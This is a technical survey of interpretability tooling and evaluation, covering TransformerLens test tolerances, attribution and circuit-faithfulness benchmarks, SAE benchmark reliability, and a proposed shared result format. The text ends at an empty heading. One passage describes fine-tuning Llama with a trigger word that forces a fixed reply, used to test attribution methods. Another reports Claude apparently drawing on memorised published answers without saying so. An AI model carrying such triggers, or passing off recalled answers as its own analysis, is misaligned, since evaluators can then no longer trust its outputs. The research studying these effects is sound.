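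Some of TransformerLens' default limits are loose. The general hook test in *transformer_lens.benchmarks.hook_registration module* lets half of the activations differ from HookedTransformer's. A separate test of the hooks that researchers use most has a limit of 0.02, and a test of ablation effects has a limit of 0.002. *transformer_lens.benchmarks.component_benchmark module* is stricter, allowing a difference of only 0.0001 when it compares components such as attention blocks with Hugging Face's. Individual runs can use stricter limits than the defaults, so a "pass" means little unless the developers also publish the limits.

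Most of the models the bridge can load have also probably not gone through all of these tests. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.tools.model_registry.verify_models module*, a run tests up to ten models per architecture by default, starting with the most downloaded. Version 3.0 was released with 48 architectures, so a default run would test at most 480 of about 9,000 models, though later runs can add more.

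Large models are especially hard to test because phase 1 keeps two copies in memory. For a model with 30 billion parameters at four bytes each, the two copies need 240 GB. Developers can halve this by turning off the Hugging Face reference, but then they can't compare the model with the original.

They sometimes use a miniature model instead. According to the change log on GitCode, the adapter for GLM-4.7-Flash matched Hugging Face's outputs exactly on a tiny version of the model, but the full model, with more than 30 billion parameters, remained unverified. A tiny model can reveal a wrong connection between components, but its settings may differ from the full model's. This tiny model's name suggests that its weights are random, yet it scored 69.3 for text quality in phase 4. A model with random weights shouldn't produce meaningful text, so this phase is probably not very demanding.

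### Telling a bug from rounding error

Two correct programs rarely give exactly the same activations, because computers round numbers and the order of the calculations affects the rounding. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence*, a guide for people who write adapters, gives typical limits for the largest difference between the bridge and Hugging Face:

| Number format and attention code | Usual largest difference |
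|---|---|
| 32-bit, standard ("eager") attention | Below 0.00005 |
| 32-bit, PyTorch's faster attention | Below 0.0005 |
| bfloat16 (a 16-bit format), standard attention | Below 0.01 |

A small difference can still come from a bug. For example, the normalisation step in Llama adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero, and an adapter that reads this constant under the wrong name may use a different value. The guide recommends running both versions in 64-bit precision to distinguish a bug from rounding error. Rounding errors should shrink by about eight orders of magnitude, so a difference of 0.00003 would fall to about 3 × 10⁻¹³. If the difference stays about the same, the code has a bug.

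The guide also recommends testing a single token first, which reveals most adapter errors, and then longer inputs. The longer inputs are necessary because a single token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is 1 whatever its query and key are. A one-token test would therefore have missed the ERNIE 4.5 error described earlier, in which the bridge rotated the wrong pairs of numbers in the queries and keys.

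Testing one text at a time can miss other problems. Bergson is a library that computes a separate gradient for each example. *Numerical Stability*, part of its documentation, warns that some models give inconsistent gradients when run on several examples together. It attributes this to fast implementations of attention, and Bergson has a command that tests for it. Inconsistent gradients could affect gradient-based attribution even if the model's predictions look right.

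### Mixture-of-experts models

Rounding errors can have larger effects in mixture-of-experts models. These models have several MLPs, called experts, in a layer. A router scores the experts for each token, and only the highest-scoring experts process it. If two experts have router scores of 2.000 and 1.999, a rounding error of 0.002 can change which one the model uses. The token then passes through a different MLP, and its activations can change by much more than 0.002.

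TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports a test on Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, in half precision. The standard deviation of the absolute error in the logits, compared with the default model, was about 0.002. An error of 0.002 in one token's logit changes the ratio between its probability and another token's by only about 0.2%. But a standard deviation can hide a few large errors, and the page doesn't give the largest one. Researchers who patch activations in a mixture-of-experts model should check whether the router chose the same experts in both runs.

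The page suggests reducing the error by loading the weights without folding or centring, which the bridge does by default, or by choosing a more precise number format.

### Comparing libraries on the same transformer

TransformerBridge's tests also allow an indirect comparison between TransformerLens and NNsight. NNsight runs Hugging Face's model, so if the bridge matches that model to within 0.00005, it should match NNsight's activations about as closely. This assumes that both libraries use the same tokens, number format and attention code, and that NNsight reads the intended activation. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ran the same patching task in both libraries, but they did so to measure speed.

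There is less evidence on whether attribution libraries agree when applied to language models. The tests that compared the same method across libraries used heart recordings and DNA. Lee and colleagues tested a language model but used Captum's tools for every method. These results can't show whether Captum, Inseq, Interpreto and SHAP give the same token scores.

Inseq calls Captum to compute attributions, so comparing the two would mainly test how each library prepares the text and aggregates the scores. A mistake in Captum's method would affect both, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the scores are correct. Interpreto and SHAP have their own implementations and would be better checks.

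Feature ablation on the sentence about Mary and John would be a good first test for Captum and Interpreto. If both libraries replace the same words with the same text and use the difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John" as the output, their results should match up to rounding, since ablation only subtracts one output from another. If the results matched for ablation but not for Integrated Gradients, the researchers could rule out most differences in how the libraries load and run the model, and focus on the baseline, the integration rule and the aggregation.

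## How explanations are tested

Two libraries can agree on scores that don't match what the model does, so researchers also have to compare explanations with the model itself. They can change the parts an explanation marks as important and see how the output responds. They can also build a model whose workings they already know and check whether a method finds them. For circuits, they also compare new explanations with published ones.

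### Deletion and insertion curves

The deletion curve is a common test for token scores. The researcher removes the token with the highest score, runs the model, removes the next token, and continues until none are left. If the scores are right, the output should fall quickly. Let D(k) be the output after removing the k highest-scoring tokens from a text of d tokens. The deletion score is the average height of the curve:

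deletion = (1/d) Σₖ [D(k − 1) + D(k)] / 2

The sum runs from k = 1 to d, and a lower score is better. Suppose two attribution methods rank the same four tokens differently, and the probability of the answer changes like this:

| Tokens removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Method B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.55 |

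Method A does better because its first choice removes most of the probability. The insertion curve starts from an empty or neutral text and adds the highest-scoring tokens first. The insertion score uses the same formula, but higher is better.

Both curves depend only on how the scores rank the tokens. An explanation that gives "Mary" 90% of the total score gets the same result as one that gives it 30%, if the ranking is the same. Infidelity, a metric in Captum, also tests the size of the scores. It alters the input at random many times, compares the change in output that the scores predict with the actual change, and averages the squared errors.

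### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Two related measures test a chosen set of tokens, r, such as the top 20%:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

A good set of tokens scores high on comprehensiveness, because the model needs them, and near zero on sufficiency, because they are enough to produce the output. Lower sufficiency scores are therefore better, despite the metric's name.

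Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree. In the earlier example, a model predicts golf if Dave is a lawyer or lives in Palm Coast. If r contains only "lawyer", sufficiency is 1 − 1 = 0, which is perfect, but comprehensiveness is also 1 − 1 = 0, because the model still predicts golf from "Palm Coast". If r contains both facts, comprehensiveness rises to 1 and sufficiency stays at 0.

Quantus, which Anna Hedström and colleagues published in 2023, collects more than 30 metrics for evaluating explanations in one Python package. It includes no datasets, so users supply their own. Lee and colleagues caution that most such metrics give only a rough idea of how methods compare, because nobody knows the right scores for an ordinary model.

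### Inputs unlike the training data

Removing "Mary" from the example sentence leaves "When and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 probably saw few sentences like this in training. If the probability of "Mary" falls, the cause could be the missing name or the broken grammar. An attribution method could therefore get a good deletion score by picking words that the grammar depends on. The problem is worse for sufficiency tests, which may leave the model with three unconnected words.

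Researchers can replace tokens with realistic text instead of deleting them. Changing "Mary" to "Anna" keeps the sentence natural, but it measures the effect of having one name rather than another, not the effect of having a name at all. Researchers can also retrain the model on texts with missing words so that such texts are no longer unfamiliar. However, the result then applies to the retrained model, which may rely on different words from the original.

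Testing every method on the same kind of unnatural text makes the comparison fair only if broken grammar affects all the rankings equally, which it won't if one method favours grammatical words. One can also defend deletion itself by arguing that a network computes an output for any input, so an explanation should hold for all inputs. That matters to someone studying how a model handles damaged text, but not much to someone who wants to know why it gave a particular answer to a normal sentence.

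Realistic substitutes are probably the best default for language models, as long as researchers publish them with the scores.

### XAI-Units

For each test in the XAI-Units benchmark, Lee and colleagues set a small network's weights by hand so that the network follows a known rule, such as a weighted sum or a logical AND, and generate data to go with it. In most cases, the correct score for an input is the change in output when that input moves to zero.

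The researchers ran seven attribution methods from Captum on 1,000 examples per rule and repeated the test with five random versions of each network. The table shows the average squared error for four rules; an error of zero is perfect.

| Method | Conflicting inputs | Interacting inputs | Logical AND | Meaningful zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
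| Input × gradient | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.094 | 11.899 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| LIME, linear | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.064 | 0.000 |
| LIME, lasso | 0.092 | 0.090 | 0.058 | 0.004 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.355 | 0.000 |

No method is best in every column. The last column covers inputs where zero is meaningful, such as a heart rate of zero. Input × gradient fails on these inputs because it multiplies the gradient by zero.

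Gradient-based methods can miss inputs that cancel each other out. Suppose a network outputs x − 5c if that is positive and 0 otherwise, with x = 3 and c = 1. The output is 0 everywhere on the line from the zero baseline to this input, so Integrated Gradients gives both inputs a score of 0. Yet removing c would raise the output to 3. Shapley values detect this effect because they average each input's contribution over both orders of adding the inputs. Adding x first raises the output by 3 and adding c then lowers it by 3, while adding c first leaves the output at 0 throughout. The scores are therefore 1.5 for x and −1.5 for c.

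The right answer still depends partly on convention. In the golf example, ablation gives each fact a score of 0, while Shapley values give each ½. A benchmark based on one of these answers will count the other as an error.

Lee and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on the same data. Most errors were higher than on the handmade networks, partly because the trained networks didn't follow the rules exactly. But for conflicting inputs, the error of Integrated Gradients fell from 0.175 to 0.060. The researchers suspect that a trained network spreads the conflict over many neurons, so fewer gradients vanish. The handmade networks may therefore exaggerate this weakness of Integrated Gradients. Lee and colleagues accept that good or bad results on handmade networks may not carry over to real use.

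### A trigger word in Llama

XAI-Units includes one test on a real language model. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to give a fixed one-token reply whenever a prompt contains a trigger word. A good method should give that word nearly all of the score. They also made a version that responds to the trigger more reliably but is worse at other tasks. The table shows the proportion of the score on the trigger word.

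| Method | First version | More reliable version |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

The order is the same for both models, but the first model's scores are all close to zero, and most have standard deviations larger than the average. Shapley sampling is also so slow that it was run on only 100 prompts, compared with 1,000 for the other methods.

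Integrated Gradients came last, although it was among the best methods on several of the small networks. This is a good reason not to choose a method for language models based on its results on tabular data. The test suits feature ablation unusually well, because removing a single word stops the behaviour.

### Circuit faithfulness

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define the faithfulness of a circuit as:

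faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

Here m is a measure of the behaviour, such as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". N is the full model, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. A score of 0 means the circuit recovers none of the behaviour, and 1 means it matches the full model on m.

Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4, patching in every component's activations from a sentence with the names swapped gives −4, and the circuit gives 2. The circuit's faithfulness is then (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75. Wang and colleagues used a simpler ratio without the ∅ terms, which would give 2 / 4 = 0.5 for the same circuit, so scores from two papers are comparable only if both use the same formula.

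Faithfulness can also exceed 1, because a circuit may leave out components that work against the answer. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a score of 3.48 for a circuit in Pythia-70M, a small open model. That circuit favours the answer far more strongly than the full model does, so it describes the model poorly despite the high score.

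### Zero ablation and mean ablation

The score also depends on what replaces the ablated components. Suppose a model's output is the sum of two components. A always outputs 10. B outputs 1 on average and 2 on this input. Ablating each one changes the output by these amounts:

| Ablation | A | B | More important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 10 | 2 | A |
| Set to the mean | 0 | 1 | B |

Zero ablation measures a component's total contribution, including the part that is the same for every input, while mean ablation measures only the part specific to the input being tested. Both are valid, but a method's ranking of components can score well under one test and poorly under the other.

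In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) studied how much such choices matter. They compared seven earlier papers and found that no two used the same procedure. They then retested the published IOI circuit in different ways. Wang and colleagues had mean-ablated whole components at particular token positions and reported that the circuit recovers 87% of the logit difference.

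- Ablating the connections outside the circuit, instead of whole components, gave much higher scores. With separate token positions, the median was well over 100%.
- Replacing activations with values from another prompt gave lower scores than replacing them with means.
- Ablating at every token position also lowered the scores.

The first result is awkward because it comes from the test that best fits the claim by Wang and colleagues, who described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions.

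The score even depends on whether the averaging is done before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 / 2.25 = 89%. Calculating the percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Miller and colleagues found the same pattern in the IOI circuit, along with a few prompts that scored tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore average near 100% while behaving quite differently from the model on many prompts.

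Seth and colleagues cite this work for the reversed ranking of circuit-finding methods. Miller and colleagues conclude more broadly that nobody can say which circuit is best for a task without first specifying the ablation and the metric. They recommend mean ablation for studying how GPT-2 picks the right name once it is going to output a name, and zero ablation if the study should also cover how it decides to output a name at all.

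### Transformers with known circuits

Researchers have tested explanations on transformers whose circuits they already knew. The program Tracr produces such transformers by compiling a short algorithm directly into their weights. One Tracr model calculates, at each position, what share of the characters so far are "x". For "y, x, z, x, w", it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

In this model, one connection carries only token positions to an attention head. Positions are the same for every input of a given length, so patching in the connection's value from another input of that length changes nothing. Setting the value to zero removes the position information. Like component A, the connection therefore belongs to the true circuit under zero ablation but not under patching.

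An earlier study had treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer, and three circuit-finding algorithms based on patching failed to recover it fully. When Miller and colleagues used the patching circuit as the correct answer instead, and adapted two of the algorithms to work on connections, all three scored perfectly. Researchers therefore need to specify the ablation even when they know the algorithm the model implements.

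Compiled weights differ from trained ones, so for InterpBench, published in 2024, Rohan Gupta and colleagues trained transformers to contain a chosen circuit. Mueller and colleagues trained such a model for the IOI task and checked whether each method ranked the circuit's connections above the others. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen connection from the circuit scores higher than one from outside it. A perfect ranking gives 1, and guessing gives about 0.5.

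EAP-IG-activations, a version of EAP-IG that averages gradients between two sets of activations, scored highest at 0.81. EAP-IG-inputs, which averages them between two inputs, scored 0.71, and plain EAP scored 0.73. Patching each connection exactly scored 0.28, below the 0.44 for random scores. These results cover one model and one task, and Mueller and colleagues note that the tasks in InterpBench are fairly simple because people designed the circuits. A high score shows that a method can find a circuit of this kind, which may be neater than those in ordinary models.

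### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

MIB, a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, mostly uses ordinary models, for which nobody knows the true circuit. Its circuit track covers four tasks: IOI, addition and subtraction, simple questions about an object's colour, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. MIB specifies the corrupted version of each prompt and keeps part of the test data private, so developers can't tune their methods to it.

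MIB scores methods at many circuit sizes instead of one. If k is the share of the model's connections in the circuit, and f(k) is that circuit's faithfulness, the two metrics are:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well a method's circuits do the task, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far their behaviour is from the full model's, so 0 is best. Suppose circuits with up to half of the model's connections have a faithfulness of 1.5, and larger circuits have a faithfulness of 1. The method's CPR is then 1.25 and its CMD is 0.25. If the smaller circuits had a faithfulness of 0.5 instead, CPR would fall to 0.75, but CMD would still be 0.25.

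The table shows CMD for some of the methods.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen 2.5 | ARC (easy), Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.03 | 0.03 | Not tested |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | Not tested |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
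| EAP for whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

EAP-IG-inputs did best on average across both metrics. Exact patching was best on GPT-2 but poor on Qwen, possibly because it was so slow that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples. It also tests each connection alone, and removing many together may have a different effect. Information flow routes, the method behind the LM Transparency Tool, compares activations without changing any. It did worse than random on IOI with Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1.

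The benchmark ablates by patching from the corrupted prompt, which favours methods that do the same. EAP's CMD on GPT-2 was 0.03 with patching but 0.29 with mean ablation, and testing circuits with mean ablation might narrow or reverse that gap.

Small circuits also have little effect on CMD, even though a person who wants to read and understand a circuit needs a small one. Circuits with under 10% of the connections account for only a tenth of the range of k, so a method could fail completely on every circuit below 1% and add just 0.01 to its score.

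Later entries improved on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods. One team averaged the scores from several methods, including three versions of EAP. This achieved a CPR of 2.43 for IOI on GPT-2, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG-inputs and 2.30 for exact patching. However, the team tested it on only three combinations of model and task.

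Another team calculated EAP-IG scores on repeated random samples of the training data and discarded connections whose scores kept changing sign. This method's CMD was 0.01 or 0.02 in several cases, but it was 0.45 on the colour questions with Llama 3.1, worse than EAP's 0.09. Most of the improvements in CMD were about 0.01, so they probably matter less than failures of this size.

### SAE features and plain neurons

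MIB's second track tests whether a method can find where a model stores a piece of information. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm that the model might follow, then changes one of its variables and the matching part of the model. For example, 17 + 25 carries a 1 to the tens column, while 30 + 47 carries nothing. If the researcher replaces the carried digit in the first sum with the one from the second, the algorithm gives 32 instead of 42. If the method has found the right part of the model, patching in that part's value from the second sum should also change the model's answer to 32. The score is the percentage of tests in which the model's answer matches the algorithm's.

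Mueller and colleagues compared distributed alignment search, the trained intervention that pyvene supports, with methods that select units from a ready-made set. The units were SAE features (from Gemma Scope or a similar set for Llama), principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), or neurons (here, the individual numbers in an activation). The table shows the average score across layers.

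| Method | Position of the answer, ARC (Gemma 2) | Continent of a city (Gemma 2) | Carried digit (Llama 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 76 | 75 | 54 |
| Selected neurons | 63 | 66 | 47 |
| Selected principal components | 64 | 63 | 37 |
| Selected SAE features | 54 | 64 | 38 |
| Whole activation | 43 | 48 | 35 |

Distributed alignment search had an advantage because it trains its directions for the variable in question. The comparison between SAE features and neurons is fairer because the same procedure selected from both. SAE features did no better than neurons, and in most cases did worse, although an SAE takes far more work to produce.

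This is strong evidence against using current SAEs to locate a concept the researcher has already defined. MIB doesn't test whether SAEs can find concepts nobody thought to look for, because every variable in it comes from a hypothesis written in advance. Low scores can also mean the hypothesis is wrong. Every method scored poorly on the carried digit, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not use one.

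One team in the later competition reported large gains on this track from methods that can find curved patterns in the activations as well as straight directions.

### SAEBench

MIB compares SAE features with other units, while *SAEBench* (2025) is a set of tests for comparing SAEs with one another. People who design new types of SAE often use SAEBench to show an improvement, so its tests need to be reliable enough to detect small differences.

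In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran six SAE benchmarks five times each on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. He calculated from the spread that the scores of two SAEs, run once each, must differ by about 3.93 times the standard deviation before the difference is meaningful. Chanin also worked on a SAEBench test that this audit leaves out.

| Test | What it measures | Score | Smallest reliable difference |
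|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | How well one feature identifies a concept, such as a language | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| sae-probes | The same, with 113 datasets instead of 5 | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can use a feature's label to predict when it is active | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, cause | Whether changing features changes the intended fact | 0.676 | 0.075 |
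| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | Whether removing features removes a classifier's bias | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | Whether removing features harms one classifier but not others | 0.094 | 0.083 |

In the last row, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself.

Chanin trained four very different SAEs and tested them repeatedly during training. With 500 features removed, the scores in the last two tests fell as training went on, so an untrained SAE would look better than a finished one. He advises against using either test. He also trained SAEs on artificial activations made from 16,384 known features. When the bias-removal test removed many features, its scores fell as these SAEs matched the true features better.

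Similar SAEs are even harder to tell apart. Chanin trained four variants of one type, with three random seeds each. Only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those assess only how well the SAE reconstructs activations. On several others, a different variant scored best with each seed. Published claims that a small change improved an SAE therefore deserve little confidence if they rest on one training run, unless the improvement is large. Chanin considers sae-probes the most reliable of the tests.

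### Interpretability agents

After finding a circuit, researchers still have to work out what each part does. AI agents can now attempt this, and a natural test is whether they reach the same conclusions as published studies. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) ran this test on six circuits from earlier papers, each with 8 to 64 attention heads.

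An agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 proposed explanations for each component of a circuit and tested them with TransformerLens, using the logit lens, activation patching and attention weights. Claude then grouped components with similar roles, and GPT-5 judged which published description each explanation matched. A simpler system received a fixed set of experimental results and explained them in one step.

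Both systems matched the published explanations fairly well, and the agent did about as well as the simpler system despite averaging 14.2 experiments or other tool calls per component. Haklay and colleagues then found several reasons not to trust this result.

The published explanations may be wrong or incomplete. One paper described head 2.6 of Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", which attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently support this, and when Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that repeated the published label would have scored better than one that questioned it.

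Claude may also have remembered the answers. When the researchers asked it about the IOI circuit without giving it any data, it listed the groups of heads and their roles, including L9H9, L9H6 and L10H0 as name movers. GPT-5, the judge, also knew the circuit. Claude had not said in its analysis that it recognised the task, and its explanations mostly used different terms from the original paper, so reading them wouldn't have revealed the problem. For another task, Claude guessed much of the published algorithm from the prompts alone.

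To test whether Claude used the experimental results at all, the researchers mixed them with scrambled copies. Performance dropped sharply once the scrambled share exceeded 70%, so memory can't fully explain Claude's performance. Below that level, performance barely changed, either because Claude could still detect the pattern through the noise or because it was partly relying on memory.

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that doesn't need published explanations. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's predictions. They measured this for every pair of heads and used the size of the change as the distance between them. For each head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its group, and b its average distance to those in the nearest other group. Its silhouette score is:

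s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

If a is 0.2 and b is 0.5, the score is 0.6. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The average over all heads measures how well the grouping fits the model's behaviour.

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Agent, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Acronyms, GPT-2 small | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
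| Coloured objects, GPT-2 medium | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Tracking objects in boxes, Llama 7B | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The agent's groups were better than random ones on average, but clearly worse than the published groups for three of these four circuits. The agent had looked competitive in the earlier comparison with published explanations. Its best run on the acronym circuit beat the published groups, which a test based on agreement with those groups would have counted as a mistake.

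The swap test covers only the grouping of heads. An agent could put the three name movers together, describe their job incorrectly, and still get a good score.

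## What a shared standard would have to specify

Faithfulness scores depend on choices that researchers often leave unstated, such as the ablation value. A shared standard would make libraries describe these choices in the same way. It would need five layers:

1. names and tensor shapes for the parts of a model
2. exact definitions of operations, such as mean ablation
3. a result record, which is a saved file with an explanation and the settings needed to reproduce it
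4. an evaluation protocol, which sets the data, metrics and controls for testing explanations
5. conformance tests, which give a fixed input and the output that every library following the standard must produce

Several projects already cover some of these layers. Outside language model research, *An Open API Architecture to Discover the Trustworthy Explanation* (Wang, Liu and Huang, 2024) describes a web interface designed to explain the predictions of cloud AI services.

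| Project | Names | Operations | Result record | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnterp | Main components | Few | No | No |
| TransformerBridge | Detailed, with shapes | Weight changes | No | No |
| Inseq | No | Attribution and aggregation settings | JSON file | No |
| CircuitKIT | Takes TransformerLens' names | Ablation settings | CircuitScores | Six checks |
| MIB | Names for a circuit's connections | One type of ablation | Circuits that teams submit | Fixed data and metrics |
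| Cloud service API | No | No | Settings and history of each run | One consistency measure |

None of these projects offers conformance tests for other libraries. Nnterp and TransformerBridge come with tests, but these check only how each library itself handles a model.

### Names and shapes

A standard name has to identify one activation exactly. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* comes closest to this, listing each name with its tensor shape. When GPT-2 small processes the sentence about Mary and John without a start token, the residual stream after a layer has the shape 1 × 14 × 768 (one text, 14 tokens, 768 numbers per token). A layer's attention scores have the shape 1 × 12 × 14 × 14, because each of the 12 heads scores every pair of tokens.

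Even this list isn't precise enough for a standard. The name `blocks.{i}.attn.hook_out` appears in it twice, once for the output of the attention block and once for the residual stream after that output is added. Both tensors have the same shape, so checking shapes won't distinguish them. A standard could avoid this ambiguity by defining each name with a formula, such as Attention(x) for the first activation and x + Attention(x) for the second, where x is the residual stream entering the layer.

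The list also gives two shapes for a layer's queries, 1 × 14 × 768 and 1 × 14 × 12 × 64. Both hold the same numbers, but code that selects head 9 works only with the second.

Nnterp's list of names is shorter and probably easier to agree on, but Dumas leaves queries, keys, values, MLP neurons and mixture-of-experts routers for future work. Researchers who study single heads or neurons would need a longer list.

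New architectures make agreement harder. Some models have AltUp layers, which carry several versions of the residual stream. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components package*, `hook_out` returns all the versions stacked together for these layers, while the older name `hook_resid_post` returns only the active one. In GPT-2, both names return the same tensor. Hybrid models mix several types of layer, so layer 0 may lack a component that layer 5 has. TransformerLens has a function that lists the layers containing a given component.

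A standard could require only a few names, such as those for the residual stream entering and leaving each layer, and make the rest optional. Libraries would then need a common way to report which optional names a model has.

### What each operation means

Libraries can use the same word for different calculations, and earlier sections showed that these differences can change scores and even reverse rankings. A standard could let users choose the setting, as long as every option has a name and a formula and each library reports which one it used.

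| Ambiguous instruction | What the standard has to settle |
|---|---|
| Use GPT-2's weights | Whether the library folds or centres them |
| Use a zero baseline | Which embeddings become zero |
| Use 50 steps | Where the 50 points lie and how much each counts |
| Give one score per word | How to combine the scores of word pieces |
| Replace the activation with its mean | Which texts and token positions go into the mean |
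| Explain the probability of "London" | Which tokens count as "London" |

A standard could adopt the five named switches that TransformerLens already has for weight processing, such as `fold_ln` for LayerNorm folding. The zero baseline needs more work, because a standard would have to specify which embeddings are set to zero. GPT-2 adds a position embedding to each token's embedding before the first layer. Setting only the token embeddings to zero removes the words but keeps their positions, while setting both to zero removes the positions too.

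Splitting words into tokens caused a similar problem in the Turkish pronoun study. Some occupation names, such as "bilim insanı" (scientist), span several tokens, and Sarti and colleagues used only the first token's score. If two tokens score 0.1 and 0.4, this rule gives the word 0.1, whereas adding them gives 0.5.

The mean used in mean ablation can also be computed in several ways. Suppose an activation averages 2 at the first token position and 4 at the second. Mean ablation at the first position sets the activation to 2 if each position has its own mean, but to 3 if both share one. CircuitKIT offers both options.

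The last row of the table matters because one word can match several tokens. To track "London" and "Lyon", nnterp looks for the first token of each word, with and without a leading space. This gives four tokens, including "Lon" and "Ly", which can also begin other words. A library that tracks only the token for " London" may report a lower probability for the same output.

Attribution methods have enough in common for one set of definitions to cover many of them. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) points out that methods for scoring inputs, training data and model components all rely on perturbations, gradients or linear approximations. It also cites earlier work that treats eight input attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, LIME and Kernel SHAP, as ways of fitting a simple model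 to the real one. In that framework, the eight methods differ only in which nearby inputs they use and how they measure the error. A standard could describe each method by these two choices, but would still need separate rules for tokens and aggregation.

### A complete result record

The record below is an Integrated Gradients explanation of why GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" over "John". The scores, output values, software versions and model revision are made up.

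```yaml
format_version: 1.0.0
created: 2026-10-07
model:
  name: openai-community/gpt2
  revision: 607a30d                      # not listed
  weight_processing: none                # not listed
  number_format: float32                 # not listed
  attention_code: eager                  # not listed
software:                                # not listed
  captum: 0.9.0
  torch: 2.9.0
  transformers: 4.57.0
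input:
  text: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
  token_ids: [2215, 5335, 290, 1757, 1816, 284, 262,
              3650, 11, 1757, 2921, 257, 4144, 284]
  start_token_added: false               # not listed
target:
  quantity: logit_difference
  token_ids: [5335, 1757]                # Mary minus John
  position: 13
method:
  name: integrated_gradients
  steps: 50
  integration_rule: gauss_legendre       # not listed
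  baseline: zero
  baseline_applies_to: token_embeddings  # not listed
  aggregation: sum                       # not listed
output_at_input: 3.21                    # not listed
output_at_baseline: 0.15                 # not listed
scores: [0.05, 2.10, 0.10, -0.60, 0.05, 0.05, 0.00,
         0.10, 0.05, 0.80, 0.15, 0.05, 0.05, 0.10]
```

"Not listed" marks fields that don't appear by name in the published descriptions of Inseq's JSON files, CircuitScores or Wang and colleagues' records. All three have general headings such as "metadata", "configuration" or "parameters" that may include some of these fields. Inseq probably saves the aggregation rule there, for example. But another program can't reliably find a field that has no fixed name.

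A reader can use the two output values to check the result without running the model. The output changes by 3.21 − 0.15 = 3.06 and the scores add up to 3.05, so the approximation of the integral is close. The model revision matters because developers can replace the files behind a model's name. The number format may matter less for token scores. Sarti and colleagues found very little difference when they ran GPT-2 XL in 8-bit precision, but they describe this as a minimal manual check.

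Existing formats also differ in how easily other software can read them. Programs in almost any language can read Inseq's JSON. In Seth and colleagues' example, CircuitKIT saves a circuit as a `.pt` file, PyTorch's own format, which is awkward to open without PyTorch.

Wang and colleagues record settings separately from runs. A task sheet holds the dataset, the method and its parameters, and each run of that sheet gets its own record of the time, status, results and computing resources. A standard could copy this design for methods that involve chance. Ten runs of Shapley sampling could then share one set of settings, while each run's record held its own seed and scores.

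### An evaluation protocol

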